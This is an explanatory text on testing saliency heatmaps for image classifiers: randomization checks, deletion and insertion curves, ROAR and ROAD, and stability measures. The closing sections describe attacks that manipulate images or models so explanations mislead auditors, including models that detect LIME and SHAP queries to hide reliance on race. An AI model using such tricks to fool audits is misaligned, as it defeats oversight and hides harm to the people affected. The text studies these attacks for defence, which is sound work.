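Besides testing whether a heatmap changes, a random network can show whether a particular finding is remarkable. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain activity related to the people's emotions, because it ran many comparisons without correcting for chance. The paper argues that AI researchers make similar mistakes when they accept an explanation without checking whether the same method would find one in a random network.

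Suppose a heatmap places 60% of its positive attribution inside the lungs. This sounds like evidence that the network has learned to look at the lungs, but they fill much of the X-ray, and a random network might do the same. The auditor can make 20 networks with the same architecture and different random weights, compute their heatmaps and calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that reach 60%) / (20 + 1)

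If none of the 20 random networks reaches 60%, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. If three do, p is 4/21, or about 0.19, and the finding is no longer remarkable. Twenty networks are enough to get below the threshold, and they need no training.

Random weights are only one possible comparison, and an auditor should choose the one that matches the claim being tested. A network trained on shuffled labels would show whether the 60% depends on the diagnoses, and a partly trained one would show whether it appears early in training. Randomizing a single block of layers would test whether the 60% depends on that block.

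*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls beating a random network "a low bar". Several incompatible explanations of the same network may all pass this test, so passing doesn't show which of them is right.

### What a pass and a fail justify

A pass shows that the heatmap depends on the weights in some way, but not that the highlighted pixels matter to the output. Suppose a program adds up all the weights of a network and uses the total to seed a random-number generator, which then draws the heatmap. The same network always gives the same heatmap, and a network with different weights gives a completely different one. The program therefore passes, even though its heatmaps don't indicate which pixels matter to the output.

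For this reason, the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats passing the weight test as a necessary condition. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists the test as a measure of faithfulness, although passing it does not establish that a method is faithful. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) concludes only that its new saliency method is sensitive to the weights, because its heatmaps became less correlated with the original as more of a network became random.

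A small change can be enough for a method to pass the sanity checks. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) changes gradient times input and LRP to use the gradients of all the logits, not just the chosen one, and to set some pixels to zero. Both methods then pass, though the paper says only that the changes "possibly" improve the heatmaps.

Passing the test also doesn't help much in choosing between methods. Hedström and colleagues tested ten methods, and the heatmaps from all ten changed to some degree, so all ten pass if any change counts. Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to decide whether randomization has an effect, not to rank methods that pass. Deciding whether there is an effect still requires a threshold, which the tester should set in advance from reruns on the unchanged network.

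A failed test can justify a stronger conclusion, but the tester first has to rule out other causes. The network's output must have changed, and a skip connection can prevent that. The similarity score must not be high just because the heatmaps are smooth or the input image is visible in them. If the trained and random networks might respond to the same region, the tester should repeat the test on a task where they must respond to different regions, such as the joined photographs.

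If the heatmap still doesn't change, it is unsuitable for debugging the network or for showing what it learned from the data. An auditor can sometimes reach this conclusion for one application without knowing why the heatmaps match. On the bone X-rays, Guided Backpropagation may have highlighted outlines that both networks responded to. But the heatmap couldn't show whether the network had been trained, so it was no evidence that the network had learned to estimate a child's age.

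## Does the output change when the highlighted regions are altered?

A perturbation test changes the image and keeps the network fixed, the reverse of a randomization test. If a heatmap marks the pixels a network relies on, hiding those pixels should lower the class score quickly. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) built deletion and insertion curves on this idea, and they have become the most popular measures of faithfulness. Petsiuk and colleagues wanted a measure that didn't rely on outlines drawn by people, because a network may recognise a car partly from the road beneath it.

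### Computing the curves

The deletion test has five steps:

1. Rank the pixels by attribution, highest first.
2. Record the network's probability for the predicted class on the intact image.
3. Give the next batch of pixels the replacement value, such as black, and record the probability again.
4. Continue until every pixel has the replacement value.
5. Plot the probability against the fraction of pixels removed, and calculate the area under the curve.

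In the deletion test, a small area under the probability curve is good because it means the probability fell early. The insertion test starts from an image with every pixel replaced and restores the pixels in the same order, so a large area is good. Deletion therefore measures something like comprehensiveness along the whole ranking, and insertion measures something like sufficiency.

If the tester records the score at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% removed, the area is

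area = 0.25 × (½s₀ + s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + ½s₄)

Suppose heatmap A gives the scores 1, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 when the replacement value is black. The area is 0.25 × (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.05), or about 0.39. The table compares this area with that of heatmap B, for the same image and network, and also shows the results with blur in place of black.

| Replacement | Heatmap | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
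|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.39 |
| Black | B | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.51 |
| Blur | A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.64 |
| Blur | B | 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.51 |

A does better than B when the highlighted pixels are blackened, but worse when they are blurred. These numbers are invented, but they could arise if A highlights many scattered dots and B highlights one solid region. Blackening the dots destroys the detail there, while blurring fills each dot with the average of its surroundings and leaves most of the evidence in place. Blurring the solid region can remove the detail throughout it.

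Deletion and insertion curves depend only on how the heatmap ranks the pixels, so doubling every attribution doesn't change them. They can also fail to penalize a heatmap that highlights too much. *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* (Singh, Barsky and colleagues, 2026) compares two heatmaps of the same synthetic image of digits. One covers far more of the image than the network needs, but their deletion and insertion scores are almost the same.

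### One name for several tests

Petsiuk and colleagues used different replacements for the insertion and deletion curves. For insertion, they started from a blurred image, because restoring pixels onto a plain background can create false evidence. The network might mistake an oval patch on a grey canvas for a balloon, for example. For deletion, they replaced pixels with a constant value, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings.

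RISE, which was introduced in the same paper as the two tests, did best on both. On ResNet-50, its deletion area was 0.108 against Grad-CAM's 0.123, and its insertion area was 0.727 against 0.677. But RISE finds important pixels by darkening random parts of the image towards black, and the deletion test also blackens pixels, which gives RISE some advantage on that test.

Researchers still use the same two names for different procedures. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) reports deletion and insertion with grey as the replacement for both. *FRInGe* (2026) follows the protocol of Petsiuk and colleagues but uses blur for both, and it also rescales the scores:

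rescaled score = (score − score of blurred image) / (score of original − score of blurred image)

It then cuts off anything below 0 or above 1. If the original scores 0.8, the blurred image 0.2 and a partly blurred one 0.5, the rescaled score is 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5. Rescaling is useful because a network that starts at 0.6 would otherwise get a smaller deletion area than one that starts at 1, even if both lose the same share of their score at every step. But a rescaled area can't be compared with a raw one.

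*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), which introduces a saliency method based on statistical dependence, reports that sharper heatmaps do better on deletion and more spread-out ones do better on insertion. It argues that deletion is the better metric because the early steps test images close to the original, while insertion starts far from it. The paper's own method also does best on deletion, though the point about distance doesn't depend on that.

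### Images the network has never seen

A convolutional network only accepts complete images, so a tester has to fill each removed region with something, and the resulting image may be unlike any in the training data. If the score then falls, the cause may be the missing evidence or the unfamiliar image.

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out square patches of a photograph of a flatworm. ResNet-50's prediction changed to "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches were black. The prediction changed whether the patches were the most important, the least important or chosen at random. Across many ImageNet photographs, the model's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Once a quarter of the image was black, the new predictions mostly had little to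 do with what was still visible.

Blacking out regions can make a faithfulness test uninformative. Jain and colleagues computed LIME heatmaps for a ResNet-50 and blacked out the regions each heatmap ranked highest. They repeated this using heatmaps from a second ResNet-50 trained from a different random start, heatmaps from a different type of network, and random rankings. The first network's predictions changed at about the same rate in all four cases, so the test couldn't distinguish the network's own heatmaps from random rankings.

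With a vision transformer, a tester can avoid this problem by leaving out some of the image patches. When Jain and colleagues did this, the transformer's prediction stayed the same much longer, and when it did change, the new prediction was usually related to the old one. For example, the prediction for the flatworm image changed to sea slug. The LIME heatmap made for the transformer now outperformed the other three rankings, as it should.

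Unusual images are a worse problem for insertion than for deletion. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) measured how unusual an image is by the distance between its representation inside the network and that of its nearest neighbour in normal data. They found that 80% of the area under the insertion curve accumulates while the images are still highly unusual, whereas 80% of the area under the deletion curve accumulates while they are fairly normal. This may explain why insertion rankings hardly changed when they tried 11 replacements. A method does well at insertion if it quickly makes the image look normal again, whatever the replacement was, so the stable ranking is weak evidence that insertion measures faithfulness well.

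### How the replacement picks the winner

Picard and colleagues tested more than 15 saliency methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs and found that the methods' deletion rankings depended heavily on what replaced the deleted regions. The replacements included black, the average colour, noise, shuffled pixels and local averages.

No amount of extra data would fix this, as the earlier linear model 3a + b shows. At a = 1 and b = 6, setting b to 0 lowers the output by 6, while setting a to 0 lowers it by only 3. Gradient times input, whose attributions are (3, 6), therefore scores better on a deletion test that replaces features with zero. If the test instead lowers each feature by 0.5, the output falls by 1.5 for a and 0.5 for b, so the gradient, (3, 1), scores better.

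Picard and colleagues prove that, for linear models, which saliency methods get the best possible deletion score depends on how the input is altered. Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE get it when features are replaced with zero, while the plain gradient and SmoothGrad get it when uniform noise is added. The tests disagree because they remove different things. Sarpong and Commey similarly point out that the meaning of a feature's "absence" always depends on assumptions.

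A good replacement should remove the information in a region and keep the image ordinary. None of the existing replacements that Picard and colleagues tested did both. Filling a region with black or noise tends to remove more information but makes stranger images, and gentler changes leave evidence behind. Networks often made confident predictions even for images made entirely of replacement pixels, which should have left them undecided. Picard and colleagues propose generating, for each network, a replacement image that produces no activity in the network's second-to-last layer. This improved the trade-off, but it makes the test even more specific to one network.

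### ROAR: remove and retrain

Jain and colleagues also found that a convolutional network copes much better with black patches if its training images contained them. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, had already built a test on this idea, called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It works as follows:

1. Compute a heatmap for every training and test image.
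2. Replace the top 10% of pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
5. Repeat with 30, 50, 70 and 90% of the pixels.

The new network has learned to ignore the replacement colour, so the colour itself should no longer cause errors. If accuracy still falls a lot, the pixels highlighted by the heatmap must carry information about the class.

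Hooker and colleagues first showed how much retraining matters. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet images, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a network retrained on such images reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information, and most of the original drop occurred because the network had not been trained on images altered this way.

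They also tried an artificial dataset with 16 features, only 4 of them informative, and ranked the useless features first. Without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly as these features were replaced, which made the worst possible ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held steady until all 12 useless features had been replaced.

The main result was that several popular methods performed poorly. The table gives ImageNet accuracy after replacing the 90% of pixels ranked most important and retraining, so lower accuracy is better.

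| Ranking of the pixels | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| Random | 63.5% |
| Edge detector | 65.9% |
| Gradient | 66.8% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.2% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 70.4% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.1% |
| VarGrad | 10.4% |

The gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than random. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better. Both compute the gradient for 15 noisy copies of the image, as SmoothGrad does. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of the gradients, and VarGrad takes their variance. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered over the image, but they left explaining this to future work.

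One objection to ROAR is that it tests a new network. Suppose a pneumonia classifier relies entirely on a hospital's marker, and a faithful heatmap highlights it. ROAR removes the marker from every X-ray and trains a replacement, which learns to diagnose from the lungs and performs just as well. The heatmap then scores badly, even though it correctly showed what the original classifier used. This score would mislead an auditor who wants to know whether the deployed network uses a shortcut.

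Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is a different one, but argue that a fall in accuracy makes it very likely that the removed pixels were informative to the original network. They test several percentages of removed pixels because they expect accuracy to drop suddenly once every copy of redundant information is gone. That helps if the heatmap eventually ranks the lungs highly too, but a faithful heatmap for a network that uses only the marker need not do so. ROAR also takes a lot of compute, and it evaluates a method over a whole dataset, so it can't show whether one patient's heatmap is faithful.

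### Class information in the shape of the hole

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) illustrates another problem with retraining. In its example, a network classifies whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good heatmap highlights the object, so the test replaces the object with a plain colour. The retrained network still gets every answer right by using the position of the plain patch, and because accuracy hasn't fallen, the good heatmap fails the test.

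The leak can be written in terms of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let C be the class, M the mask that marks the replaced pixels, and x′ the altered image. Rong and colleagues start from the identity

I(C; x′) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side is the information the altered image gives about the class, which limits how accurate the retrained network can be. The terms on the right are what the image adds once the mask is known, what the mask gives by itself, and what the mask adds once the image is known. In the left-or-right task with two equally common classes, the mask fully determines the class, so the second term is 1 bit. The first term is 0 because the image has nothing left to add, and the third is 0 because the mask can be read off the plain patch in the image. The altered image therefore gives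 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit about the class, all of it from the mask.

To measure the leak on real photographs, Rong and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a network on the masks alone, without any of the photographs' pixels. With masks from one version of Integrated Gradients, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with about 85% for a network given the full images.

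### ROAD: hide the hole

To make replaced pixels hard to spot, ROAD ("remove and debias") sets each removed pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours plus a little noise. The four direct neighbours each have a weight of 1/6, and the four diagonal ones 1/12. If the direct neighbours all have the value 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the new value before noise is 4 × 0.6/6 + 4 × 0.3/12 = 0.5. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, the software solves the equations for all the missing pixels together.

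Rong and colleagues checked this on eight versions of Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation. They ranked the methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. With a fixed replacement colour, the two rankings had a correlation of about 0, and one version of Integrated Gradients was the worst of its family in one order and the best in the other. With the new replacement, the correlation rose to about 0.6.

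The new replacement also made retraining almost unnecessary. Rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of only 0.15 under the fixed colour, but 0.84 under the new replacement when the most important pixels were removed first. ROAD therefore skips retraining, which cut the time to evaluate one method from over an hour to about half a minute. This also avoids the objection to ROAR, because ROAD tests the same network that the heatmap is supposed to explain.

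### Blurring the heatmap improves its score

ROAR and ROAD scores both depend partly on the shape of the removed region, and neither retraining nor careful filling corrects this. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared removing random single pixels with removing one random rectangle of the same total area, using no network to choose either. On bird photographs with half of the area removed, accuracy after retraining was 71% for the single pixels and 28% for the rectangle. Scattered gaps leave neighbouring pixels that carry nearly the same information, while a rectangle can cover the whole bird.

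If solid shapes do better, blurring a heatmap should raise its score, even though blurring uses only the heatmap and so can't add information about the network. When Song and colleagues blurred heatmaps slightly before the test, the score improved in 76 of 81 comparisons under ROAR and 78 of 81 under ROAD. Many of the improvements were small, and Grad-CAM, whose heatmaps are already smooth, showed no clear pattern. But the smoothness of the masks alone accounted for 82 to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy between methods.

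This casts doubt on the large lead of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Their heatmaps may highlight what the network uses, but removing whole objects would have lowered accuracy even if they didn't. A fairer control would be a random ranking as smooth as the heatmaps, such as random blobs instead of random dots. Song and colleagues want researchers to keep using ROAR and ROAD but report the smoothness of the heatmaps next to the scores.

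### Breast MRI: four replacements

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested seven methods on a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. Five are class-specific, meaning they give a different heatmap for each class. Two of these are Grad-CAM and HiResCAM, a variant that multiplies gradients and activations cell by cell instead of averaging the gradients first. The other three, gradient attention rollout, Grad-SAM and GMAR, combine the transformer's attention weights with gradients. The last two of the seven methods, attention rollout and last-layer attention, are class-agnostic because they use attention weights alone.

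Poolpol and colleagues ran the deletion test on the class-specific methods with four ways of removing patches. "Black" and "white" replaced them with values far outside the range of any test scan, and "minimum" used the darkest value in the same scan. Attention masking makes the transformer ignore the removed patches, so it needs no replacement value. The table shows the deletion areas, where lower is better. It omits GMAR because the study gives two different scores for it under attention masking.

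| Method | Black | Minimum | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

When patches are replaced with black, the best method beats random order by only 0.009, and HiResCAM is slightly worse than random. With attention masking, the best methods beat random by 0.176. The margin with black is probably small because a few black patches disrupt the network wherever they are, but an auditor who tried only black might conclude that none of these heatmaps reveals much about the network.

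In Poolpol and colleagues' table, the choice of replacement has the largest effect on how clearly the test separates good methods from random ones. Their conclusion that the ranking of the methods depends strongly on the replacement is broader than the table supports. Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout swap places, but they are the top two under every replacement, and their confidence intervals always overlap.

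The study also shows that class-specific and class-agnostic heatmaps need separate comparisons. The deletion test follows the probability of one class, so a heatmap made for that class has an advantage over one that is the same for every class. To remove it, Poolpol and colleagues averaged each class-specific method's heatmaps over the three classes. These are the deletion areas under attention masking:

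| Method | For one class | Same for all classes |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.475 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.336 | 0.409 |
| HiResCAM | 0.417 | 0.421 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.412 | 0.403 |
| Last-layer attention | – | 0.407 |
| Attention rollout | – | 0.413 |

Grad-CAM drops from joint first to last and loses most of its lead over random order. Its advantage over attention rollout may therefore come largely from targeting a specific class. However, the averaged versions also used absolute gradients instead of setting negative values to 0, which could also have made Grad-CAM worse. The class-specific score is still the relevant one for a doctor who asks why the network predicted "malignant".

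These results come from one network and 116 test scans, and the network was right only 57% of the time. As Poolpol and colleagues note, a heatmap can be faithful to an inaccurate network, but the ranking of the methods might differ for a more accurate one.

### Wafer inspection: a lead that depends on zero

Chip makers test every chip on a silicon wafer and map the faulty ones, whose pattern can reveal what went wrong in the factory. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, trained four types of network to recognise nine classes of wafer map. They paired a plain vision transformer (ViT-Tiny) with attention rollout and the others with Grad-CAM, choosing the method that seemed to fit each network best. They then ran RISE on all four. The table gives the deletion areas for one trained network of each type.

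| Network and its own method | Zero | Blur | RISE instead, zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, attention rollout | 0.221 | 0.693 | 0.093 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.700 | 0.096 |
| ResNet18, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.559 | 0.091 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.681 | 0.130 |

With zero as the replacement, attention rollout has a large lead, and the order was the same in all three training runs. With blur, ResNet18 comes first, and the two networks that led under zero come last. Anyone who chose the top system under zero would therefore have picked one of the two worst under blur. The order isn't exactly reversed, since Swin-Tiny is now slightly behind ViT-Tiny.

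Zero is a sensible replacement value for wafer maps because it stands for the background, where there is no chip. Replacing a faulty chip with zero deletes the evidence of the fault. Blur spreads the fault over its neighbours, and since attention rollout highlights small scattered spots, much of the pattern survives. A blurred map also contains in-between values that no real wafer map has. The case for zero is therefore strong here, but it depends on what zero means in this dataset and wouldn't carry over to an X-ray.

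The first column also can't show that attention rollout is a better method than Grad-CAM, because the networks differ too. ViT-Tiny was the least accurate of the four, and the areas are not rescaled for each network's starting probability. In the RISE column, where all four networks get the same method, the areas lie between 0.091 and 0.130, so most of the gap came from the methods.

RISE also beat every network's own method, perhaps again partly because it finds important pixels by setting them to zero, as the test does. RISE needed 4,000 runs of the network per image, so Jia and colleagues suggest using it to audit faster methods offline.

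Even this result didn't hold on other images. Jia and colleagues repeated the comparison on photographs of manufactured products, some of them damaged, with networks pretrained on ImageNet. RISE did worse than Grad-CAM on all three networks where Grad-CAM was used. On ResNet18, for example, RISE had a deletion area of 0.886 and Grad-CAM had 0.413 (lower is better). RISE did better only than attention rollout, with 0.656 against 0.770, and a finer grid of masks didn't solve the problem. Attention rollout had the worst deletion area of the networks' own methods on these photographs, but its heatmaps overlapped most with the damage people had marked.

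Jia and colleagues conclude that faithfulness, as these tests measure it, depends on the model, the explanation method and the perturbation. Evidence from MRI scans, wafers and linear models supports this. The statement "Grad-CAM has a deletion area of 0.34" is therefore incomplete without the model and perturbation used.

An auditor should therefore choose the perturbation to fit the claim. On an X-ray with a pneumothorax, black is as unsuitable for a deletion test as it is for a baseline, but replacing the dark area with realistic healthy lung would test whether the network needs the signs of leaked air. The auditor should also test random rankings, including smooth ones, with the same replacement, and then try a second defensible replacement. If heatmap A scores better with one replacement and heatmap B with the other, the auditor can report which heatmap better predicts the effect of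 each replacement, but has no grounds for calling either more faithful overall.

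## How stable is a heatmap?

A stability test changes something that should make no difference, such as a random seed or faint noise, and checks whether the heatmap stays the same. Perturbation tests, by contrast, alter an image enough to change the network's output. Heatmaps can change for four reasons, and each needs its own measurement.

| Source of change | What varies | What stays fixed | Measurement |
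|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | The random samples in LIME, SHAP or RISE | Model and image | Spread of each attribution over repeated runs |
| Small input changes | The image, very slightly | Model and method | Largest change in the heatmap |
| Retraining | The training seed | Training data, image and method | Similarity between the retrained models' heatmaps |
| Manipulation | The image or the model, on purpose | The model's outputs | Distance from the original heatmap, or closeness to the attacker's target |

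### Running the same method twice

A saliency card can record that RISE is not deterministic, but how much its heatmaps vary depends on the image and the number of masks. Suppose a pixel is visible in 2,000 of RISE's 4,000 masked images, and the model's scores for those 2,000 images have a standard deviation of 0.2. The pixel's attribution is the average of those scores, so its typical sampling error is 0.2/√2000, or about 0.0045. Halving that error takes four times as many masks. If two distant pixels have true attributions of 0.402 and 0.400, another run with 4,000 masks could easily reverse their order.

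An auditor can measure how much a heatmap varies between runs by running the method ten times on the same image and calculating the standard deviation of each region's score. If two regions' scores differ by less than this spread, the heatmap doesn't support ranking one above the other.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes this kind of estimation error from non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations fit a model equally well. More samples reduce estimation error, but they can't show which explanation is right.

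### Small changes to the image

Yeh and colleagues measure input stability with maximum sensitivity, the largest change in the attributions within a distance r of the image:

maximum sensitivity = max ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖, over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r

Here φ(x) is the list of attributions for image x, and the double bars stand for the length of a list of numbers, usually the square root of the sum of their squares. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, divide the change in the attributions by the change in the image:

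local Lipschitz estimate = max ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖ / ‖x′ − x‖, over all nearby x′

For example, suppose a model returns the larger of two features, max(a, b). The inputs (1.01, 1) and (1, 1.01) are about 0.014 apart, and the output is 1.01 for both. But the gradient is (1, 0) at the first input and (0, 1) at the second, a change of 1.41, so the ratio of gradient change to input distance is 100. If the inputs are ten times closer together, the gradient still changes by 1.41, so the ratio rises to 1,000. The ratio therefore has no upper limit for the gradient of a ReLU network, while maximum sensitivity stays finite.

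The Shapley values with a baseline of (0, 0) barely change, from (0.51, 0.50) to (0.50, 0.51), and their ratio is only 1. Both methods describe the model correctly. The gradient shows which feature currently controls the output, so it switches abruptly when b overtakes a. The Shapley values divide up the whole output, to which a and b contribute almost equally.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found similar jumps in trained networks. When they made a barely visible change to a photograph of a bull mastiff, the network's probability for that breed only fell from 0.7308 to 0.7307. The gradient heatmaps, however, looked remarkably different. They also tested seven methods on handwritten digits, and small changes affected all seven, LIME the most. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola attribute this to LIME's use of superpixels, groups of neighbouring pixels that it switches on and off together. Sampling noise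 could also contribute, because dividing by a tiny distance magnifies any difference between two runs. Using the same random samples for both images would remove that effect.

Testers estimate the maximum in both measures by searching a limited number of nearby images, so the true value may be higher. Multiplying every attribution by 10 also multiplies both measures by 10, so methods are comparable only if their heatmaps are on the same scale. Neither formula requires the model's output to stay the same, so testers have to check that separately.

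### The constant-shift test

One program might store a picture with black as 0 and white as 1, while another stores the same picture with black as −1 and white as 0. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) built a test on this by adding a constant to every input and adjusting the network to keep its outputs identical.

A unit in the first layer computes w·x + k, where w is its list of weights and k is a constant called the bias. If every image x becomes x + m, the tester replaces k with k − w·m:

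w·(x + m) + (k − w·m) = w·x + k

The next layer receives the same numbers as before, so the output can't change. The weights are also the same, so the gradient doesn't change either.

The earlier model 3a + b outputs 9 at a = 1 and b = 6. Subtracting 1 from both inputs gives (0, 5), and the corrected model, 3a + b + 4, also outputs 9 there.

| Method | Original encoding | Shifted encoding |
|---|---|---|
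| Gradient | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline of zeros | (3, 6) | (0, 5) |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline shifted with the input | (3, 6) | (3, 6) |

With a baseline of zeros, feature a's attribution drops to 0. A completeness check would not reveal the problem, because the attributions of 0 and 5 still add up to the difference between the output of 9 and the new baseline output of 4.

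Kindermans and colleagues ran the test on a network for handwritten digits. The gradient and Guided Backpropagation heatmaps stayed the same, while gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros changed. Integrated Gradients passed when the baseline was the darkest value in the data, because that value shifted with the images. But when they added a checkerboard pattern instead of a single number to every image, this baseline failed too, and the checkerboard appeared in the heatmap. SmoothGrad did not help, because it averages the underlying method's heatmaps over noisy copies of the image, and the average still depends on the encoding if that method does.

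Kindermans and colleagues conclude that a method which fails this test is unreliable. With Integrated Gradients, the specification can also be at fault. On their digits, a baseline of zeros is a black image in the original encoding and a white one in the shifted encoding, so the two heatmaps are computed against different images. Applying the same shift to the baseline always solves this, even for the checkerboard, since (x + m) − (x′ + m) = x − x′. An author should therefore describe the baseline as a picture, such as "black", and not just as "zero". This also matters for X-rays, because software often subtracts the average brightness first, so zero becomes a shade of grey.

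### Manipulating the image

An attacker can search for the small change to an image that affects its heatmap most. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) changed photographs this way while keeping the network, the saliency method and the predicted label fixed. In one photograph, the label stayed "trailer truck" while the highlight moved from the truck to a cloud above it. The attacks worked on the gradient, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, though Integrated Gradients was the hardest to manipulate.

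Ghorbani and colleagues also added random noise to 512 photographs. At one noise level too faint to affect the label, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000, on average, for each of the three methods. But the overall shape of the heatmaps didn't change much. An auditor who needs to know which lung is highlighted may therefore get a stable answer even if the scores of individual pixels change.

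Tiny changes can have large effects because an image contains so many numbers. Suppose a unit adds up 150,528 pixel values using weights of equal size whose squares sum to 1, so each weight has a size of about 1/388. Changing one value by 0.01 hardly affects the sum, but changing every value by 0.01 in the direction of its weight's sign moves the sum by about 3.9. The output also changes in this simple model, but in deep networks the directions that most affect the heatmap can differ from those that most affect the output.

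Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further by choosing the new heatmap in advance. They kept the network fixed and altered the image, leaving the predicted class unchanged and all the class probabilities nearly constant. They could give a photograph of a dog the heatmap of a cat, or make the heatmap spell out a sentence. The attack worked on six methods, including Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and LRP, with 100 images for each.

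They trace the problem to curvature. All the images with the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. Moving a distance of 1 along a circle turns the perpendicular by about 0.6 degrees if the radius is 100, and by about 57 degrees if the radius is 1. Where a network's surface curves sharply, a small step along it turns the gradient a lot without changing the output. The surfaces of a ReLU network have corners, where the gradient changes direction abruptly. The inputs (1.01, 1) and (1, 1.01) lie on either side of such a corner in max(a, b).

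### Smoothing as a defence

Dombrowski and colleagues round off the corners by replacing each ReLU with a softplus function:

softplus(z) = (1/β) × log(1 + e^(βz))

A large β makes this almost identical to a ReLU, and a small β makes it rounder. They proved that the change in the gradient's direction is at most βC times the distance moved along the surface, where C depends on the network's weights, so halving β halves the limit. In their experiments, a β of around 1 recovered heatmaps close to the originals from manipulated images. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed heatmap directly, but this is much harder.

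SmoothGrad gave similar protection, but it needs a separate gradient for each noisy copy, typically 10 to 50 of them. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves a limit for SmoothGrad and for a variant of LIME:

‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖ ≤ (steepest slope of the model / 2σ) × ‖x′ − x‖

σ is the standard deviation of the added noise. If the steepest slope is 10, the ratio is at most 50 with σ = 0.1 and at most 25 with σ = 0.2. In practice, SmoothGrad averages over a limited number of randomly perturbed copies of the input, so its heatmaps also vary somewhat between runs.

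A smoothed heatmap explains the smoothed network rather than the ReLU network that made the patient's prediction. At z = 0, for example, a ReLU returns 0, but a softplus with β = 1 returns about 0.69. The specification should therefore include the smoothing parameter (β or σ), and faithfulness tests should use the original network.

### Manipulating the model

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, changed models while keeping their predictions on real data the same. LIME and SHAP query a model with artificial samples, which often look unlike real data. The altered models detected such samples and applied a harmless rule to them. On real cases, they still used only a sensitive attribute, such as race in data about criminal defendants. The LIME and SHAP explanations mostly described the harmless rule, so they looked innocent.

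These experiments used tabular data, not images. Image versions of LIME and SHAP could have the same weakness, since a photograph with blacked-out patches is also easy to recognise as artificial.

Gradients have a similar weakness. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) shows that someone can manipulate a model's gradients without changing its outputs on real data, because those outputs don't determine how the model responds to unrealistic changes in the input. Suppose features a and b are always equal in the data. The models f = a and f = 5b − 4a then agree on every real case, but their gradients are (1, 0) and (−4, 5). One remedy is to keep only the part of the gradient that points along the real data, where a and b change together. Both models then get (½, ½), which prevents the manipulation but gives b half the credit even in the model that ignores it.

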